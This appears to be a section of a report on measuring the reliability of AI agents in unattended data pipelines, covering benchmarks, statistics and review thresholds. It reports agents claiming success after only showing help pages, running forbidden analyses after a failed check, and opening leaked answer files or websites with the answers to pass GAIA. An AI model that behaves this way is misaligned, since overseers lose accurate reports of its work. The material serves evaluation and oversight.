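In the last two tests, the only correct outcome is for the pipeline to fail and report the failure. These tests matter because agents often continue when they should stop. *DMAIC-Bench* gives agents pairs of industrial datasets that lead to the same decision point. In one dataset, a statistical check passes and the analysis should continue, while in the other the check fails and the agent should stop or change course. Across 13 models, agents made the right choice 92% of the time when the check passed and 19% of the time when it failed.

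The scoring was strict because running a forbidden calculation counted as an error even if the final report left it out. But in 174 of the errors, the agent had computed the failed check correctly before it ran the forbidden analysis.

Telling agents that a justified stop counted as finishing the task helped some of them. GPT-6 Astra's share of correct stops rose from 23% to 79%, but its share of correct continuations fell from 82% to 67%. A test with only bad data would not have revealed the drop in correct continuations, and a pipeline that always stopped would have passed such a test.

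### The Princeton reliability tests

The broadest attempt to measure reliability separately from accuracy comes from Princeton University. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, first published in February, borrowed four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and defined twelve measures across them:

| Dimension | What it covers | How the researchers measured it |
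|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, steps and cost on every run | Five runs of each task |
| Robustness | Stable accuracy under faults, new data formats and rewording | Accuracy with the change divided by accuracy without it |
| Predictability | Confidence that matches actual success | The agent rates its own answer from 0 to 100 |
| Safety | Few broken rules and little harm from them | A language model reads the run's log |

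The overall score averages the first three dimensions. Safety stays separate because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still have a good average.

The final version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It tests them on 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves web searches and files, and on 26 airline customer-service tasks from *τ-bench*. Accuracy rose steadily over that period, but reliability improved only a little overall, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA. Neither benchmark is a data-analysis pipeline, and the researchers tested only one harness on each, so a builder can't use the scores to predict how reliable a particular pipeline will be.

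Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* now includes GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two newer Gemini models. All four were clearly more accurate than their predecessors, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA. The most accurate agent on the leaderboard, at 80.0%, ranks third for reliability with a score of 0.85. The most reliable agent has a score of 0.87 and is 74.6% accurate.

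The scoring method explains part of the gap between the two trends. For a task with success rate $\hat{p}$, outcome consistency is $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36, and five failures also score 1. An agent that failed every task and had no confidence in its answers would get the maximum score for both outcome consistency and predictability. Weak agents can therefore start with fairly high reliability scores and have less room to improve. The least accurate agent on the leaderboard, at 16.7%, scores 0.69. The GAIA results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are better evidence because their scores had room to rise but didn't.

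The February version also mistakenly gave a consistency of zero to every task whose runs did not all end the same way. The general finding held after the researchers corrected the error.

Most models scored close to 1 for robustness to faults, but this is weak evidence that they can cope with broken data sources. The test software injected a fault into 20% of calls. According to the published pseudocode, it then made up to three recovery attempts itself, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. If so, only about 2% of calls returned a fault to the agent ($0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.021$). Only 5% of the injected faults were incomplete data, the fault that led to the most fabrication in Kaynar and colleagues' experiment.

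Rewording the request caused more trouble. Several models lost a lot of accuracy on GAIA when the same questions had typos, abbreviations and casual phrasing. An unattended pipeline can avoid this problem by using one fixed request that the builder has tested.

### Agents' own claims of success

An agent's statement that it has finished is not a measurement of success. In April 2026, Bouzenia and colleagues compared such statements with manual checks on 35 tasks. In each task, the agent had to install a software-analysis tool, such as one that searches code for bugs, and run it on an open-source program. The researchers then reran the agent's setup and compared its output with a reference they had made by hand. They tested four agents with four models each. These five combinations show the range:

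| Agent and model | Claimed success | Verified success |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-SWE-Agent, GPT-5-nano | 100% | 9% |
| RAG-Agent, GPT-5-mini | 98% | 6% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 57% |
| AnalysisAgent, Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 94% |
| ExecutionAgent, GPT-5-nano | 30% | 40% |

Some agents declared success after displaying a tool's help page or running it on a toy example. The claimed success rate was higher than the verified rate in 14 of the 16 combinations. The two exceptions, both with ExecutionAgent, may be due to chance, because the claimed rates are averages of three runs and the researchers checked only one run by hand.

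AnalysisAgent, which the researchers built, had the smallest gaps between claimed and verified success. It passes its output files and a summary of the run to a judge, a separate model call that can reject the agent's claim of success and send it back to work. In a single test without the judge, claimed success fell from 97% to 77% and verified success from 89% to 69%. The gap stayed at eight percentage points, so the judge seems to have helped mainly by making the agent continue until the work was done.

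These tasks leave evidence that a person can inspect, such as a bug report that names the project's own files. A wrong unemployment rate leaves no such evidence, so a data pipeline has to be tested against reference answers.

### Hidden reference answers

The tester can work out the right answers for past months by hand and store them outside the sandbox. Keeping them hidden takes care. When Princeton University's researchers audited their GAIA harness, they found that agents had access to a file containing the correct answer. File paths also included the benchmark's name, and many agents went directly to websites that host copies of the answers. An agent with internet access could likewise copy last year's unemployment rates from the statistics office's website, and its pipeline would pass the test without a working calculation.

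Public test questions can also end up in a model's training data. In July 2026, the US standards agency NIST announced a programme that tests models on datasets their developers can't access, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. A company can get similar protection by testing on its own unpublished records.

Reference answers can be wrong too. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in *τ-bench* because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. A second person should therefore solve at least a sample of the test cases independently.

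### How many runs are enough

A pipeline with a 1% failure rate has a $0.99^{300}$, or 4.9%, chance of completing 300 independent test runs without a failure. Completing all 300 therefore supports a failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. For $n$ runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed without a failure |
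|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a billion | About 3 billion |

A single failure raises the number of runs needed to meet the 1% limit from 299 to 473. The tester has to choose the number of runs beforehand, because someone who restarts the count after each failure will eventually get 299 clean runs even from a pipeline that fails more than 1% of the time. The count does have to restart after a change to the model, prompt or code, because the earlier runs tested a different pipeline.

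*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) suggests proving part of a program's behaviour mathematically and testing only the rest. Data pipelines can use a simpler version of this idea. If a database rule makes duplicate rows impossible, no test runs are needed to show that duplicates are rare.

The rule of three requires independent runs that represent future work. Suppose the 300 runs consist of 30 runs on each of ten monthly files. They test the pipeline thoroughly on those ten files but provide little evidence about the next one. If 26% of all months contained something that always broke the pipeline, ten randomly chosen months would all be free of it 5% of the time. The 300 runs therefore can't put the upper limit on the failure rate for new months below about 26%.

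The same problem affects average scores. With $M$ tasks and $N$ runs of each, Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the average success rate as

$$\frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{q}{N}\right).$$

$\tau^2$ is the variance in success probability between tasks, and $q$ is the average variance of a single run within a task. More runs per task shrink only the second term. In the simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the standard error was 7.3 percentage points. Treating all 400 runs as independent would have given 2.5 points. With the same spread of difficulty, even unlimited runs per task would leave a standard error of about 6.5 points.

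NIST distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of test questions from accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. Unattended use depends on the second. Testing a monthly pipeline on 300 separate months would take 25 years of files, so the tester has to add files from other regions or files altered in realistic ways. The added files are weaker evidence if they all share the same format.

### Two acceptance decisions

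How much evidence is enough depends on what a silent error costs. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proposes sending a result to a person when the expected loss from accepting it is greater than the cost of review, and allows for reviewers who miss errors. The proposal is theoretical, with no trial behind it. In a simplified form, let $q$ be the probability that a result is silently wrong, $L$ the cost of an undetected error, $d$ the share of errors that a reviewer catches, and $R$ the cost of a review. Review is worthwhile when

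$$q > \frac{R}{dL}.$$

With invented costs for an internal newsletter and a clinical analysis, the threshold looks like this:

| | Newsletter | Clinical analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a review | $20 | $400 |
| Cost of a silent error | $200 | $100,000 |
| Share of errors a reviewer catches | 80% | 80% |
| Error probability above which review pays | 12.5% | 0.5% |
| Error-free test cases needed to show a lower rate | 23 | 598 |

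Now suppose that each pipeline goes through a trial of 300 independent cases with hidden answers, and that both trials happen to give the same results:

| Outcome of the run | Cases | Silent errors | Upper limit on the error rate (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt without warnings | 240 | 3 | 3.2% |
| Finished after a retry or with a warning | 45 | 9 | About 32% |
| Honest failure | 15 | None | Not applicable |

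For the newsletter, the upper limit on the error rate for clean first attempts is well below 12.5%, so the office can publish those results unattended. It sends the other 60 cases (20%) to a person for review. Reviewing the 240 clean results too would cost $4,800 and prevent about $480 of harm.

For the clinical analysis, both upper limits are above 0.5%, so a person reviews every case. Reviewing the 240 clean results costs $96,000 and prevents about $240,000 of harm. Even with no silent errors among those 240, the upper limit would have been 1.2%, still too high. If better checks and a larger trial produced 800 clean first attempts with no silent errors, the limit would fall to 0.37%, and only the remaining cases would need review.

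Review alone doesn't make the clinical pipeline safe. Reviewers who catch 80% of the 12 silent errors leave two or three in 285 results, or about 0.8%. A hospital may find that rate unacceptable whatever the review costs. Lonkar therefore adds a separate upper limit for critical errors, which applies however good the other results are. With a limit of 0.1%, the trial would need 2,995 error-free cases. Few clinical teams have that many past analyses with known answers, so in practice a person will have to check every result.

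The harness should flag cases for review based on retries, warnings and failed checks, because an agent's own confidence is a poor guide to which answers are wrong. On the airline tasks, Rabanser and colleagues found that setting aside the least confident answers improved most models' accuracy no more than setting aside answers at random.

Once the newsletter pipeline is running unattended, someone should still check a random sample of its published results, because the data may change in ways the trial did not cover. Sixty checked results without an error would again support an error rate below 5%. But if the pipeline publishes one result a day and one in 20 is checked, reaching 60 checks would take more than three years, so a new pipeline needs more frequent checks at first.
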